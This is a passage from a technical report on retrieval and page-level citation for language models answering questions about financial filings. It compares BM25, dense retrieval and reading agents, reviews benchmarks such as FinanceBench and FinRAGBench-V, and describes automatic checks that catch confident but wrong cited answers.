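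Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the chunk, L is the chunk's length and A is the average chunk length. IDF(t) is larger for words that appear in few chunks. The constant k limits how much repeating a word raises the score, and b controls the penalty for long chunks. With typical settings of k = 1.5 and b = 0.75, a word that occurs ten times in a chunk of average length counts only 2.2 times as much as a word that occurs once.

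BM25 gives a lot of weight to a rare row label or an exact figure. Vectors are less sensitive to these details, so two table rows with similar labels but different numbers can have very similar vectors. The Gujarat report has many such rows. Table rows make up 86.8% of its lines, and its 58,791 numbers include only 15,960 distinct values.

Tamang and colleagues compared search methods on 51 questions about this report, with Gemini 2.5 Pro writing the answers. The chunk-based methods each split the text into table-aware chunks of 2,000 characters and returned the best eight. The researchers' own system is a reading agent that uses no chunks. The model can list the headings, search for lines containing certain words, and read up to 400 lines at a time by line number, repeating these steps until it has an answer.

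One question was about the gap between the fiscal deficit and the revenue surplus, a number the report does not print. The two figures are 47 lines apart, and in a pilot run the eight chunks from dense retrieval never included both, so the model declined to answer. The agent found both figures and subtracted one from the other to get 30,021.95 crore.

In these overall results, "grounded" is the share of answers in which every figure appears in the text the system retrieved or read.

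| Method | Correct | Grounded | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading agent | 58.8% | 58.0% | $0.058 |
| BM25 | 51.0% | 67.3% | $0.020 |
| BM25 and dense combined, then reranked | 29.4% | 72.0% | $0.022 |
| Agent with dense retrieval as its search tool | 27.5% | 42.6% | $0.050 |
| Dense retrieval | 15.7% | 47.9% | $0.023 |

Dense retrieval did worst on the most common type of question, which asks for one printed figure. It got 12.5% of these right, against 62.5% for BM25 and 70.8% for the reading agent. Letting an agent repeat the vector search helped only a little. Returning 16 chunks instead of 8 raised dense retrieval's overall accuracy to 35.3%, probably because a larger batch is more likely to include the right headings. BM25 might also have improved with similar tuning, but the researchers did not try it.

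Adding dense retrieval to BM25 made the results worse, which can happen when one method is much weaker than the other. Cheng and colleagues merge the two rankings in the usual way, giving a chunk 1/(60 + rank) points from each list. A chunk that BM25 ranks first and dense retrieval misses gets 1/61, or 0.016. A chunk that both methods rank 30th gets 2/90, or 0.022, so it ranks higher even if the first chunk is the right one.

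The groundedness scores weaken the case for the agent, since an analyst wants to trace every figure. Tamang and colleagues suggest that a system that reads more text has more chances to state a figure that isn't in it. Their definition of groundedness may also contribute, because it requires each figure to appear word for word. A correctly calculated figure therefore counts as ungrounded, and ten of the questions need a calculation.

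The results for pages are more worrying. On 41.3% of questions, the agent read a page that the researchers had marked as evidence, while dense retrieval returned one on 4.3%. These percentages match 19 and 2 of the 46 questions that have an answer in the report. But the agent answered 27 of those 46 correctly, so it must have answered at least eight without reading a marked page. Many figures appear more than once, so another page may support the answer just as well. That page could also contain the same number with a different meaning, so a correct answer does not guarantee a correct citation.

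### How far to trust that comparison

All these figures come from one document, one model and 51 questions. The document is a state government's accounts, which have far more tables than a 10-K. Dense retrieval did about as well as the agent on questions about the report's structure, where the answer depends more on words than numbers. It might do better on a 10-K's long passages of prose. The researchers used a small open embedding model (the model that produces the vectors), and a stronger one could narrow the gap.

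Tamang and colleagues built the reading agent and wrote the questions. No two systems differed significantly on the first 25 questions. The researchers then added questions about wide tables and later pages, knowing that chunk-based search tends to struggle with both. Dense retrieval's score fell from 24.0% to 15.7% as the set grew. They report all this and say readers should treat the result as "sought and found".

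The agent's lead over BM25 is not statistically significant. Only one of the two was right on 22 questions, the agent on 13 and BM25 on 9. Two simpler versions of the agent, one without the list of headings and one with a more basic text search, both scored 66.7%, so it isn't clear which of its tools help.

BM25 looks like the sensible starting point for questions about figures because it costs about a third as much as the agent and takes about a third as long. A firm that already uses dense retrieval should at least run BM25 on the same questions before paying for anything more elaborate.

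### FinanceBench from 2023 to 2026

FinanceBench is a popular test for answering questions from company filings. It has 10,231 questions, each with an answer and the supporting text (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, *FinanceBench*, 2023). The questions are about 40 US companies, according to Patronus AI's *FinanceBench* page. Patronus AI, which published the test, licenses the full set, but most researchers use its free sample of 150 questions. Each question also comes with the pages that contain the evidence (*Bad Genius*, 2026), so researchers can give a model the right pages and see how much of the difficulty lies in the search.

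In 2023, most of the difficulty was in finding the right text. Islam and colleagues tested 16 combinations of model and setup on the sample and checked all 2,400 answers by hand. According to Patronus AI, GPT-4 Turbo with a search system answered wrongly or refused on 81% of the questions. The Decoder reported in *Language models are a poor choice for answering financial questions study says* that the same model reached 79% accuracy with almost the whole report in the prompt. The model could evidently answer most of the questions once it had the text.

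By May 2026, Suresh and colleagues had nearly closed this gap. Their agent searches a collection of 84 filings, looks for keywords inside a promising filing, and opens long stretches of it. With GPT-5-mini, it answered 92.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 94.0% when the researchers gave it the right pages. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the same tools, it answered 91.8% correctly.

The agent uses 114,800 tokens per question on average, 7.8 times as many as a single search and about as many as reading one entire filing. Its advantage over putting the filing in the prompt is that nobody has to specify which filing to read.

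The paper compares this with 24.2% for traditional search and 32.7% for another team's agent that used only keyword tools. Neither figure matches a whole number of questions out of 150, so they may come from a different set of questions or average several runs. Still, the 32.7% result suggests that keyword tools alone do not make a good agent, which is a reason for caution about the Gujarat result.

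Other scores are hard to compare, because each team tests its own system and chooses its own measure.

| Source | Setup | Result on FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|
| Patronus AI (2023) | GPT-4 Turbo with search | 19% correct |
| The Decoder (2023 test) | GPT-4 Turbo, nearly the whole report in the prompt | 79% correct |
| Dadopoulos and colleagues (2025) | o4-mini with the best of 12 search setups | F1 of 44.4 |
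| Suresh and colleagues (2026) | GPT-5-mini with the agent's tools | 92.0% correct |
| Suresh and colleagues (2026) | GPT-5-mini, given the right pages | 94.0% correct |

F1 combines the share of an answer's claims that are correct with the share of the reference answer that it covers. A correct answer with extra detail can therefore score poorly, and an F1 of 44.4 doesn't mean that 44.4% of the answers were right. None of these scores measures whether the answer cited the right page. Suresh and colleagues treat a correct answer as a sign that the search worked, but the Gujarat results suggest that this inference is not always safe.

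*Enhancing Q&A with Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning and Iterative Reasoning* (2024) found nine of the 150 questions in the free sample unusable because their source documents were broken or missing. The gap between 92.0% and 94.0% is only three questions, so even a few faulty ones could change the comparison.

### A larger collection

FinanceBench's 84 filings are a small collection, and search gets harder as a collection grows. Strich, Isgorur and colleagues (2025), in *T2-RAGBench*, tested search with 23,088 questions and 7,318 extracts from financial reports, each about 924 tokens long, and found that rankings got worse as they added documents. Llama 3.3-70B answered 72.7% of the questions correctly when it had the right extract. When it had to search, the best method overall combined BM25 and dense retrieval. This put the right extract among the top three for 49.4% of questions, and the model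 answered 40.9% correctly. With dense retrieval alone, those figures were 39.8% and 35.8%, so combining the methods helped here, unlike in the Gujarat report.

This gap of about 32 points is much larger than the two-point gap on FinanceBench. The size of the collection probably explains only part of the difference, since Strich and colleagues used an older model and let it search only once.

Their scoring is also too lenient for financial work. It ignores signs and powers of ten, so if the right answer is 31, then −31 and 3.1 both count as correct. A system could read a loss as a profit, or lakh as crore, without losing a point. Some questions are also faulty. Of 1,583 wrong answers that the models gave despite having the right extract, the researchers traced about 6% to their own rewording of the questions, which often turned a request for an amount into one for a percentage, and about 5%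 to unclear original questions.

### Similar filings, restated figures and amendments

Strich and colleagues reworded the questions because most of the originals were ambiguous without the right page. A question like "What was revenue in the third quarter?" has a different answer in every company's filing. In a sample checked by financial experts, only 11.8% of the original questions had a single correct answer without the page. After a language model added details such as the company and year, 93% did. Analysts' questions often leave out the same details, so a system should fill them in from the conversation or ask the analyst for them.

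Even a complete question can lead to the wrong filing. Companies reuse much of their wording from one year to the next, and competitors describe the same risks in similar terms. The only detail that distinguishes two chunks may be a name or date printed pages earlier. BM25 and dense retrieval cannot tell the chunks apart if they lack that detail.

In *HC-RAG*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) test a system that looks for the right filing, then the right section and then the right table or passage. They used questions about 179 10-Ks from 87 companies. On questions that involve tables, the system placed the right table in the top five results 89.6% of the time, against 66.8% for the best comparable system. It found the right section 64.2% of the time, also the best result. But it found the right filing only 45.3% of the time, slightly less often than every other system in the comparison.

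Those numbers are inconsistent if "right" means the same thing throughout, because a section in the wrong filing cannot be the right section. The section score probably counts the right kind of section in any company's filing as correct. In that case, the 64.2% includes results that would send an analyst to the wrong company or year. The table score may have the same problem, so neither score measures how often a page reference would be correct.

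After a company restates its 2024 revenue, a search for "2024 revenue" can return both the original and the corrected figure with identical labels, and nothing in the older filing shows that its figure is out of date. The source record therefore needs the filing date as well as the period the figure covers. When two filings give different values for the same period, the system should show both and let the analyst choose.

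Searching only the newest document is risky when a company has amended its filing. An amendment can be much shorter than the original, as AMC's was, so a system that replaced the original with the amendment would lose most of the report, while one that ignored amendments would miss the corrections. The safest approach is to keep both, label each with its form type and link the amendment to the original.

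Years are ambiguous as well. A company whose fiscal year 2025 ends in January 2026 will file its report in 2026, and software may label the report with either year. Storing the exact end date of the period avoids the problem.

### Narrowing the search

When filings are similar, a metadata filter can use the source records to exclude chunks from the wrong company or period before the search starts. Dadopoulos and colleagues tested a version in which a language model reads a one-line summary of each document, picks the relevant files and rewords the question. Adding this to their strongest search setup raised F1 only from 44.1 to 44.4 and reduced the share of necessary facts that the search returned from 48.2% to 42.3%. They suspect that the filter was sometimes too strict or that the rewording dropped important terms.

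Adding metadata to the chunks before computing their vectors gave a much larger gain, raising F1 from 38.9 to 44.1 with the same search method. The metadata included each chunk's topics, the companies and people it names, and some questions it could answer. A language model generates this text, so it should be used only to find the chunk and never quoted in a citation.

Filters may still help despite these results, because choosing files from one-line summaries is guesswork compared with matching a company's identifier and a period's end date exactly. An exact filter should do better when the question names the company and the period, but a single wrong date in a source record will hide the right filing. If a filtered search finds nothing convincing, the system should search again without the filter and tell the user that it did. Cheng and colleagues mention that a follow-up to their S&P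 500 system first picks the filing, then searches inside it, and that it improved on their results.

Section-guided search uses the standard layout of the 10-K. *FinGEAR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a dictionary of financial terms to count how often terms related to a question occur in each section. The counts determine how many chunks to retrieve from each section. Of ten chunks, for example, six might come from management's discussion, two from the description of the business and two from the risk factors. Within each section, the system searches summaries with BM25 and sample questions with vectors, and a second model reranks the results.

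This method found 65% of the relevant passages in a test on 720 full 10-Ks with 15 chunks per question, against 28% for plain dense retrieval. The share of correct answers rose from 30.5% to 50.0%. Part of the gain may come from the embedding model, which Li and colleagues trained on questions from the same dataset, while the plain system used a standard one. Removing the section step roughly halved the F1 for finding passages when the system returned five chunks, but so did removing either the summaries or the sample questions. The experiment therefore supports the whole design more than section guidance in particular.

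A language model can also find pages through a table of contents. The system stores a tree of section titles with their page ranges, and the model picks a section and reads its pages. Every result comes with page numbers, which is useful for citations. Lumer and colleagues compared this method with an agent that used combined keyword and vector search plus metadata filters. On 75 questions, the judge preferred the search agent's answers 68% of the time. The main difficulty with the table-of-contents method was choosing the right section from its title. The judge also considered style and conciseness, so 68% is not a measure of accuracy, and the comparison doesn't show how much the filters contributed.

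Reranking has the most consistent support, provided the reranker suits the material. A reranker processes the question and a chunk together, so it can detect a wrong year or row label. Cheng and colleagues found that it raised the share of basically correct answers from 33.5% to 49.0%. Lumer and colleagues counted a chunk as relevant if it came from an annotated page, so their test measures fairly directly whether the right page comes back. With reranking, all of the relevant chunks were in the top five, up from half without it. The test had only 50 questions, so a perfect score is unlikely on a larger set.

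In T2-RAGBench, by contrast, reranking reduced correct answers from 35.8% to 30.5%. Strich and colleagues used a small general-purpose reranker, which they suspect handles tables poorly. Tamang and colleagues used the same reranker in the combined search that did so much worse than BM25. A developer should therefore test a reranker on questions about tables before relying on it, and measure how often the search returns the right page of the right filing as well as how often the answer is correct.

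## Making the model name its source

Even when the search returns the right page, the system has to link each figure in the answer to that page. A developer can ask the model to add page numbers, but the model generates them the same way as the rest of its text, so it can cite page 84 for a figure on page 48, or page 212 of a 190-page filing. Other methods rely less on the model to produce the citation.

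### Five ways to produce a citation

| Method | How it works | Can it give a page that doesn't exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Cite while answering | The model writes a citation after each statement | Yes, if the model writes the page number itself |
| Cite afterwards | The model answers, then a second pass looks for pages that support each statement | Yes, if the model writes the page number itself |
| Quote first | The model copies out a passage, then answers from it | No, if software finds the quote in the filing and reads off the page |
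| Software attaches the source | The software lists the chunks it gave the model, with their stored pages | No |
| Draw a box | The model picks a page image and gives the coordinates of a rectangle on it | Yes, if the model gives an image number that is out of range |

The main safeguard for the first two methods is to have the model choose from a list of sources. OpenAI's developer guide *Citation Formatting* describes a way to do this in which the developer labels each piece of text with a short ID, such as "block5", the model writes only the ID, and the software looks up the location. OpenAI warns that unfamiliar citation formats cause more errors, especially when the model can do little reasoning or the task is hard.

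A model can still write an ID that isn't on the list. The software can either reject such a citation or prevent it. The citeformer library prevents it by restricting the model's citations to the numbered sources the developer supplied. Neither approach stops the model from choosing the wrong page from the list.

The simplest method is to let the software attach the sources. Cloudflare's *Show source citations in responses* explains how to return an answer with the chunks the search found for it. These pages certainly exist, but they are search results, and a reader who gets eight for one figure has to work out which one matters. Cloudflare's example also merges repeated chunks into one citation per document. That suits a help center, but it discards the page, which an analyst needs.

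Quoting first lets software check the quote word for word. For tables, the quote has to include the headings. "Operating profit (loss) 54 49" is an exact quote from the invented segment table shown earlier, but it doesn't show the year, the unit or the segment.

Schreieder and colleagues counted 126 methods that use outside sources. Of these, 58% search first and cite from the results, and 18% look for evidence after writing the answer. For filings, the best default is probably a list of IDs with the page number stored in each source record, so the model never has to produce it.

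### What current products return

Anthropic's *Citations* documents a Claude feature that cites PDFs by page. The software extracts the text, splits it into sentences, and, for each cited statement, returns the exact source text and its page range. Page numbers start at 1, and the range excludes its end page, so a citation with start page 5 and end page 6 refers only to page 5. A developer who displays both numbers will send analysts to an extra page.

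According to Anthropic's tutorial *Citations* (2024), this feature never returns a location that the developer didn't supply. It had higher recall and precision in Anthropic's own tests than asking for citations in the prompt, and it costs less because the model doesn't write out each quote.

Several of the feature's limits matter for filings:

- It can cite only text. The model can read a chart, but it can't cite one, and it can't cite a scanned report that has no extractable text.
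- A prompt that asks only for JSON, a common format for structured data, may produce few citations or none. This is the format that a firm filling a spreadsheet would naturally request. Anthropic recommends asking for one line per field, such as "revenue: 412", and converting the lines afterwards.
- The software doesn't guarantee that every field will have a value or a citation, so the developer's code has to check for both.
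- Sentences are a poor unit for tables. Developers can instead supply their own blocks, which the software leaves whole. A block could hold one table with its headings, although the citation then gives a block number and the developer has to look up the page.

Google added page citations to File Search, its tool for searching uploaded documents, in May 2026. Solovyev and Dwivedi explain in *Gemini API File Search is now multimodal* (2026) that the tool records the page number of each piece of a document when it indexes the file. However, Google's documentation says only that a response "may" include citations and page numbers, and the sample code checks for a page number before printing it. Each citation also returns any custom metadata the developer attached to the file, which is a convenient place for the accession number and filing date.

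In OpenAI's example for its file search tool, a citation contains a file ID, a file name and an index, but no page number. One workaround is to upload each page as a separate file. A similar approach works with Cohere's models. Cohere's *RAG Citations* shows citations that mark the exact words they support in the answer and refer to documents by IDs the developer assigns, which can include the page number.

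### Citation recall and precision

Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *FinRAGBench-V*, give formal definitions of citation recall and precision, which they adapted from earlier work on text. For an answer *a* with a set of cited pages *C*:

recall = 1 if the pages in *C* together support *a*, and 0 otherwise

precision = (number of pages in *C* that are not irrelevant) / (number of pages in *C*)

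A page is irrelevant if it doesn't support the answer by itself and the other cited pages support the answer without it. When recall is 0, precision is also 0.

Suppose a system answers that Services had an operating profit of $54 million in the nine months to September 30, 2025, and cites PDF pages 14, 15 and 22. The figure is on page 15, the year and unit headings for its table are on page 14, and page 22 describes the sale of the Marine business.

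| Page | Supports the answer alone? | Do the other two support it? | Irrelevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | No | No | No |
| 15 | No | No | No |
| 22 | No | Yes | Yes |

Recall is 1 because the three pages together support the answer, and precision is 2/3. If the system had cited only pages 15 and 22, both scores would be 0. Page 15 has the right number but doesn't give the year or the unit.

Precision can also be low when the citations are good. Suppose the system replaces page 22 with page 30, where management's discussion gives the whole claim in one sentence. Page 30 supports the answer by itself, so it counts as relevant. Pages 14 and 15 now count as irrelevant, because neither is enough on its own and page 30 makes both unnecessary. Precision falls to 1/3, although the table is at least as good a source as the sentence.

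Recall is the more important score for tracing figures, because a missing page may leave a claim without support, while an unnecessary one takes a reviewer only a minute to check. But recall is either 1 or 0, so one unsupported figure in an answer with ten reduces it to 0. Scoring each statement separately is more informative.

### FinRAGBench-V

Zhao and colleagues built their benchmark from images of 111,999 pages, 60,780 in Chinese and 51,219 in English. The pages come from 2,209 documents, including 408 sets of financial statements along with research reports, prospectuses, news and academic papers. GPT-4o wrote 11,328 questions and answers from the page images. People then checked them and kept 1,394, of which 539 are in English.

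For each question, the system searches the page images and gives the best ten to a model. The model writes an answer, names the pages that support it, and draws a box around each supporting paragraph, table or chart. The researchers call a boxed area a block.

The search worked much better on page images than on text. For the English questions, the best image-based method returned 85.9% of the right pages in its top ten, compared with 36.4% for the best text-based method and 31.5% for BM25. Keyword search did well on the Gujarat report, but here the text methods had to rely on text that software had read from images, and many questions are about charts, where much of the information isn't text. We probably can't infer much from this comparison about searching the HTML of a 10-K.

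These are the English results for five of the thirteen models, in percent.

| Model | Correct answers | Page recall | Page precision | Block recall | Block precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 69.2 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 60.1 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.0 | 89.6 | 85.2 | 20.4 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4o | 43.4 | 90.0 | 81.8 | 54.2 | 44.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.4 | 79.8 | 78.0 | 36.7 | 34.5 |
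| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 38.0 | 68.1 | 63.9 | 39.5 | 35.0 |

The models were much better at naming a page than at drawing a box on it. The gap was widest for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had a page recall of 89.6% and a block recall of 20.4%.

The block scores are fairly rough because a model graded the citations. Zhao and colleagues compared its grades with human ratings. The correlation was 0.68 (1 would be perfect) when the model was given only the part of the page inside the box. It was 0.12, nearly useless, when the model was given the whole page with the box drawn in red. They used the cropped version for their results.

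### How a wrong answer gets a good citation

GPT-4o's citations were good for 90% of the questions, but only 43% of its answers were correct. Even if every correct answer had a good citation, at least 251 of the 539 answers (47%) cited a supporting page but were wrong.

This happens because the judge's prompt contains the model's answer and the cited pages, but not the question or the correct answer. The judge is told to decide only whether the pages cover the answer. Suppose an analyst asks for Services' operating profit in 2025 and the model answers "$49 million", which is the 2024 figure. The cited pages do contain a Services operating profit of $49 million, so the judge can approve the citation.

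A firm that chose a model by page recall would therefore have picked GPT-4o over o4-mini, which scored 15 points lower on page recall but 26 points higher on answer accuracy. For o4-mini, the minimum share of wrong answers with good citations is only 6%. A better measure for choosing a model is the share of answers that are both correct and supported by their cited pages, which can't be calculated from the two separate averages that Zhao and colleagues report.

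### Results from 2026

All of these models are well behind the current ones, and newer models make fewer mistakes of both kinds. But 2026 research suggests that similar weaknesses persist. *FinMRAGBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 887 expert-checked questions about company annual reports. Most of the questions need evidence from several pages and documents. The researchers found that current systems still failed to retrieve all the evidence and struggled with complex financial reasoning. An agent they trained to search and reason in steps did best. The retrieval failures directly affect citations, because a system can't cite a page it never retrieved.

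*MAVIS* (Song, Park and Kim, 2026), a benchmark of 157,000 questions about images, found that models' answers were less faithful to image documents than to text documents. Letting models use both made the answers more informative but widened this gap. MAVIS isn't about finance, so it is only indirect evidence about charts in annual reports.

Progress on search is clearer. A May 2026 entry on the T2-RAGBench site's leaderboard combines GPT-5.4 with a version of BM25 that uses metadata. On one of the benchmark's sets of questions about financial reports, it scored 90.3% for search. This score gives full credit when the right extract ranks first, half when it ranks second, a third when it ranks third and none below that, so the right extract was in the top three for at least 90.3% of the questions. However, the system gave the right number for only 76.1%. If the model received all three extracts,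 it got the number wrong on at least 14% of the questions despite having the evidence. The leaderboard doesn't score citations, but a citation to the right extract would have looked correct in those cases.

Models may also no longer need to draw boxes themselves. In the ParseBench-2 results given earlier, the better parsers located content on a page fairly accurately. If the parser stores a rectangle with each table, the model only has to choose the table's ID.

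### Evidence, calculations and definitions in long answers

A page is sometimes not enough to check an answer, because the answer may depend on a calculation or the definition of a financial term. *FINLFQA* (Long, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests all three with 1,008 questions about 10-Qs. Each question comes with a list of 20 financial concepts and about 40 paragraphs from the filings of two companies in the same industry and quarter. The answers average 52 words and 3.4 clauses. For every clause, the model has to name the supporting paragraphs, write a short program for any calculation, and name the concepts it used.

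The researchers compared having the model cite sources as it answered and having it add the citations in a second pass. They also tried having the model criticize and revise its own answer. These are the results for GPT-4o, in percent except for the judge's score.

| Measure | Cite while answering | Cite afterwards | Revise the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited paragraphs that experts also cited | 46.9 | 49.0 | 46.7 |
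| Experts' paragraphs that the model cited | 75.0 | 78.1 | 75.0 |
| Programs that ran | 26.3 | 9.3 | 29.8 |
| Correct numbers that appeared in the answer | 54.9 | 58.0 | 54.7 |
| Judge's score (out of 15) | 13.7 | 13.6 | 13.5 |

Citing afterwards made little difference to GPT-4o's choice of evidence, but Llama 3.3-70B chose somewhat better evidence when it cited while answering. The main difference was that the programs failed much more often in the second pass. Revision helped only with the programs, where the model could see error messages. Citing while answering therefore seems the better choice, and it needs only one call to the model.

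The judge's scores look far too high. It gave GPT-4o more than 13 points out of 15 for answers that contained little more than half of the expected numbers. The judge was also GPT-4o, so the model was scoring its own answers. On 50 examples, the judge's scores had an overall correlation of 0.85 with those of human experts, but only 0.63 on whether the evidence supported the claims.

The number check is also lenient. It accepts a number within 1% of the right one, and it treats numbers that differ by a factor of 100, 1,000 or a million as equal. Ignoring these factors is useful when one answer is in millions and another in thousands, but it may hide real unit errors.

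In 150 outputs from GPT-4o, Long and colleagues found that 25% of the errors were in the evidence, such as missing or superfluous paragraphs. Another 22% were programs that wouldn't run, 20% were misread or miscalculated numbers, and 15% were outside knowledge used without a proper citation. The errors with numbers include using the wrong unit, for example when the unit is in the table's heading. A full header path would help prevent this.

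### Did the model use the page it cites?

A page can support an answer that the model got from somewhere else. Filings are public, so the model may be repeating a figure from its training data. It may also have taken the number from another page, as the reading agent may have done in the Gujarat tests.

If a model writes "$54 million" and then a citation, the citation cannot have influenced the figure, unless the model worked out the source in its reasoning beforehand. A second pass is designed to find support for an answer already written. The failed programs in FinLFQA suggest this problem, since Long and colleagues attribute the failures to the model having to reconstruct a calculation from a finished answer. Such a program can plausibly explain the answer, but the model may have reached the number another way.

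A developer can test whether a system uses its evidence by changing the evidence:

1. Ask for Services' operating profit in 2025. The system answers $54 million and cites pages 14 and 15.
2. In a copy of the filing, change the 54 to 57 on page 15 and everywhere else that the figure appears.
3. Ask the same question several times, since answers can vary.
4. If the answer changes to $57 million, the model took it from the filing. If it stays at $54 million, the model probably remembered it.

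To find out which page the model used, the developer can set operating profit to 57 on page 15 and 58 on page 30. The model may report the conflict, which is also a useful result. Operating profit suits this test because the segment table has no total for it. If the developer changed Services revenue instead, the total would no longer add up, and the model might detect the mismatch. Removing the page is simpler than changing it, but a correct answer after that could come from the model's training data or from another page.

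Where the model got a figure hardly matters to an analyst who needs only that figure, provided the page supports it and answers the question. The source matters much more when a firm is choosing a system. A system that relies on memory can look excellent on old filings from famous companies, then fail on last week's 10-Q, a small company or a restated figure. Public benchmarks mostly use old filings, so adding a few altered filings would make a firm's own tests more useful.

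### Citing a calculated figure

No page contains a figure that the model calculated, so the citation has to identify each number that went into it, with its page, and give the formula. Services' operating margin, its operating profit as a share of its revenue, could have this record:

```
Claim       Services operating margin, nine months ended
            September 30, 2025: 20.1%
Formula     operating profit / revenue
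Input 1     Services operating profit: 54    PDF page 15
Input 2     Services revenue: 268            PDF page 15
Headings    year, "in millions"              PDF page 14
Calculation 54 / 268 = 0.2015
Note        revenue includes $9 million from an acquired
            business (PDF page 15, footnote 1)
```

Showing the inputs helps reviewers catch mistakes. If a parser reads the footnote mark as a digit, revenue becomes 2,681 and the margin becomes 2.0%, which is believable enough that a reviewer might accept it without seeing the inputs. If the 2,681 is shown next to page 15, the reviewer can find the mistake in seconds.

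The formula matters because "margin" has several meanings. Gross, operating and net margin use different profit figures, and companies define segment profit in their own ways, so the record should use the company's label for each input.

Software should do the arithmetic. In *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* (2026), having the model write a program and then running it eliminated 88.0% of arithmetic errors. Questions that combined several tables then accounted for the largest share of the remaining errors, 28.9%. A program can still divide the wrong numbers, so using one doesn't reduce the need to cite the inputs.

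The record also lets a reader check how precise the result is. The reported figures give a 2024 Services margin of 49/241, or 20.3%, which is 0.2 percentage points higher than in 2025. Because the filing rounds to the nearest million, the actual margin could be anywhere from 20.1% to 20.6% in 2024 and from 19.9% to 20.4% in 2025. These ranges overlap, so the table doesn't establish that the margin fell. These pages support only "about 20% in both periods".

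### Claims that rest on several passages

A sentence about a company often combines several claims, and a single citation at the end doesn't show which of them it supports. Consider "Services revenue grew 11%, helped by an acquisition, and management expects demand to stay strong." It is better to cite each part separately:

- The growth is a calculation, (268 − 241) / 241 = 11.2%, from page 15 with the headings on page 14.
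- The acquisition is in the footnote on page 15. It contributed $9 million of the $27 million increase, so "helped by" is fair.
- The expectation comes from management's discussion on page 30, and the answer should present it as management's view.

When a claim needs several passages, OpenAI recommends citing every source that materially supports it. When sources disagree, the model should cite the conflicting ones and describe the disagreement. It should do the same when a company has restated a figure. OpenAI's guide also includes optional instructions to use a variety of websites and well-known outlets. Developers should leave these out of a system for filings, because news coverage of a company's results is a poor substitute for the filing itself.

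Some claims describe a pattern that no single passage states, such as management becoming more cautious about demand during the year. For these claims, the answer should cite the relevant passage from each quarter's filing, with its date, and label the pattern as an interpretation. Two or three short quotes are more useful than a list of pages because the reader can judge the change in tone directly.

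Claims that something is absent are the hardest to cite. No single page can prove that a 10-K mentions no restatement. A system that retrieved only eight chunks has almost no basis for this claim, since the restatement could be in the rest of the filing. The system should search the entire document and report the filing and search terms it used, so that a reviewer can repeat the search.

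## Checking citations by machine

A program can check part of each citation before an analyst sees it. The simplest checks need only the answer and the pages the model received. More complex checks also need the table's structure, the filing's inline XBRL tags or a formula.

### Six checks, cheapest first

| Check | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The system supplied the cited page | Invented page numbers | A real page that doesn't support the answer |
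| The quote is on that page word for word | Invented or reworded evidence | A genuine quote about something else |
| The quote contains the value | Invented or miscopied figures | The right digits with the wrong unit, period or meaning |
| The unit and column headings match the answer | Thousands read as millions, or last year's figure given as this year's | The wrong row, or headings that the parser misread |
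| The value equals the XBRL tag | A wrong value, unit or period for a tagged figure | Figures without tags, and filers' own tagging errors |
| The calculation gives the same result | Arithmetic mistakes | Correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs |

In an earlier example, a model gave Services' 2024 operating profit of $49 million as the 2025 figure. If that answer cited PDF page 15 and quoted "Operating profit (loss) 54 49", it would pass the first three checks. The fourth would catch the mistake because the header path of 49 includes "2024".

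The first three checks take only a few lines of code. The program should ignore differences in spacing, or it will reject good quotes. It should also compare the quote with the original page where possible, since a quote containing the 1100 per cent loan rate in the Gujarat report would pass all three checks against the converted text.

Some checkers also require the row label. *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* (2025) counts a passage from an HTML filing as support for a figure only if the passage contains both the figure and its label or concept. This helps catch figures from the wrong row, but a figure from the wrong column still passes.

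A confident-wrong answer is a wrong answer that passes every automatic check of its evidence. An analyst has little reason to doubt one, because it comes with a real page and a genuine quote.

### How many wrong answers pass the cheap checks

In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) measured this with Filing-Evidence, a benchmark of 1,000 questions about 90 recent 10-Ks and 10-Qs from 45 large US companies. The answer key comes from the filings' inline XBRL tags. The ten main models are small open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters. Each runs on a single consumer graphics card, so a firm could use them without sending its documents to anyone else.

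Each model received a question and three pages in random order: the page with the answer, a neighboring page and a random one. The model had to return the value, its scale (such as millions), the page and the complete line containing the figure. For 125 of the questions, however, none of the pages contained the figure, so the right response was "not found". The checker first tested whether the answer was in a readable format, then applied the first three checks in the table above. Nandula did not grade plus and minus signs, because filers show negative values inconsistently.

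In the results below, "correct" is the share of the 875 answerable questions that the model answered correctly with evidence that passed. The confident-wrong columns count wrong answers to answerable questions, out of all 1,000 questions. The last column is calculated from Nandula's figures.

| Model | Correct (plain) | Confident-wrong (plain) | Confident-wrong (one retry) | Confident-wrong (reasoning) | Wrong share of passing answers (plain) |
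|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.7% | 36 | 36 | 16 | 4.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 74.4% | 112 | 118 | 56 | 14.7% |
| Granite-4.2-8B | 73.3% | 64 | 72 | 38 | 9.1% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 70.9% | 110 | 111 | 61 | 15.1% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 66.7% | 77 | 86 | – | 11.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 61.4% | 117 | 134 | – | 17.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.9% | 102 | 124 | – | 16.5% |
| Phi-4 | 57.3% | 151 | 167 | – | 23.2% |
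| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 42.3% | 105 | 105 | 72 | 22.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 17.1% | 70 | 70 | – | 31.8% |

The ten models gave 944 confident but wrong answers in the plain setup. Of these, 57% had the right digits with the wrong scale or unit, 30% came from another period or column of the right line, and 13% were about the wrong item. A check of the unit and column headings is designed to catch the first two kinds of error, which make up 87% of the total. Nandula suggests having the model also quote the column heading and the unit statement, then checking how they relate to the figure.

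This wouldn't work on every page, because for 30 of the answerable questions the page with the figure had no unit statement. Leaving those questions out only lowers the share of scale and unit errors from 57% to 54%, so the model usually had the unit available when it made these errors.

Accuracy also depended on the kind of content. Across the ten models, it was 79.2% for current-period figures in the main statements, 46.0% for segments and 41.4% for numbers in prose.

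### A wrong column in a Bank of America filing

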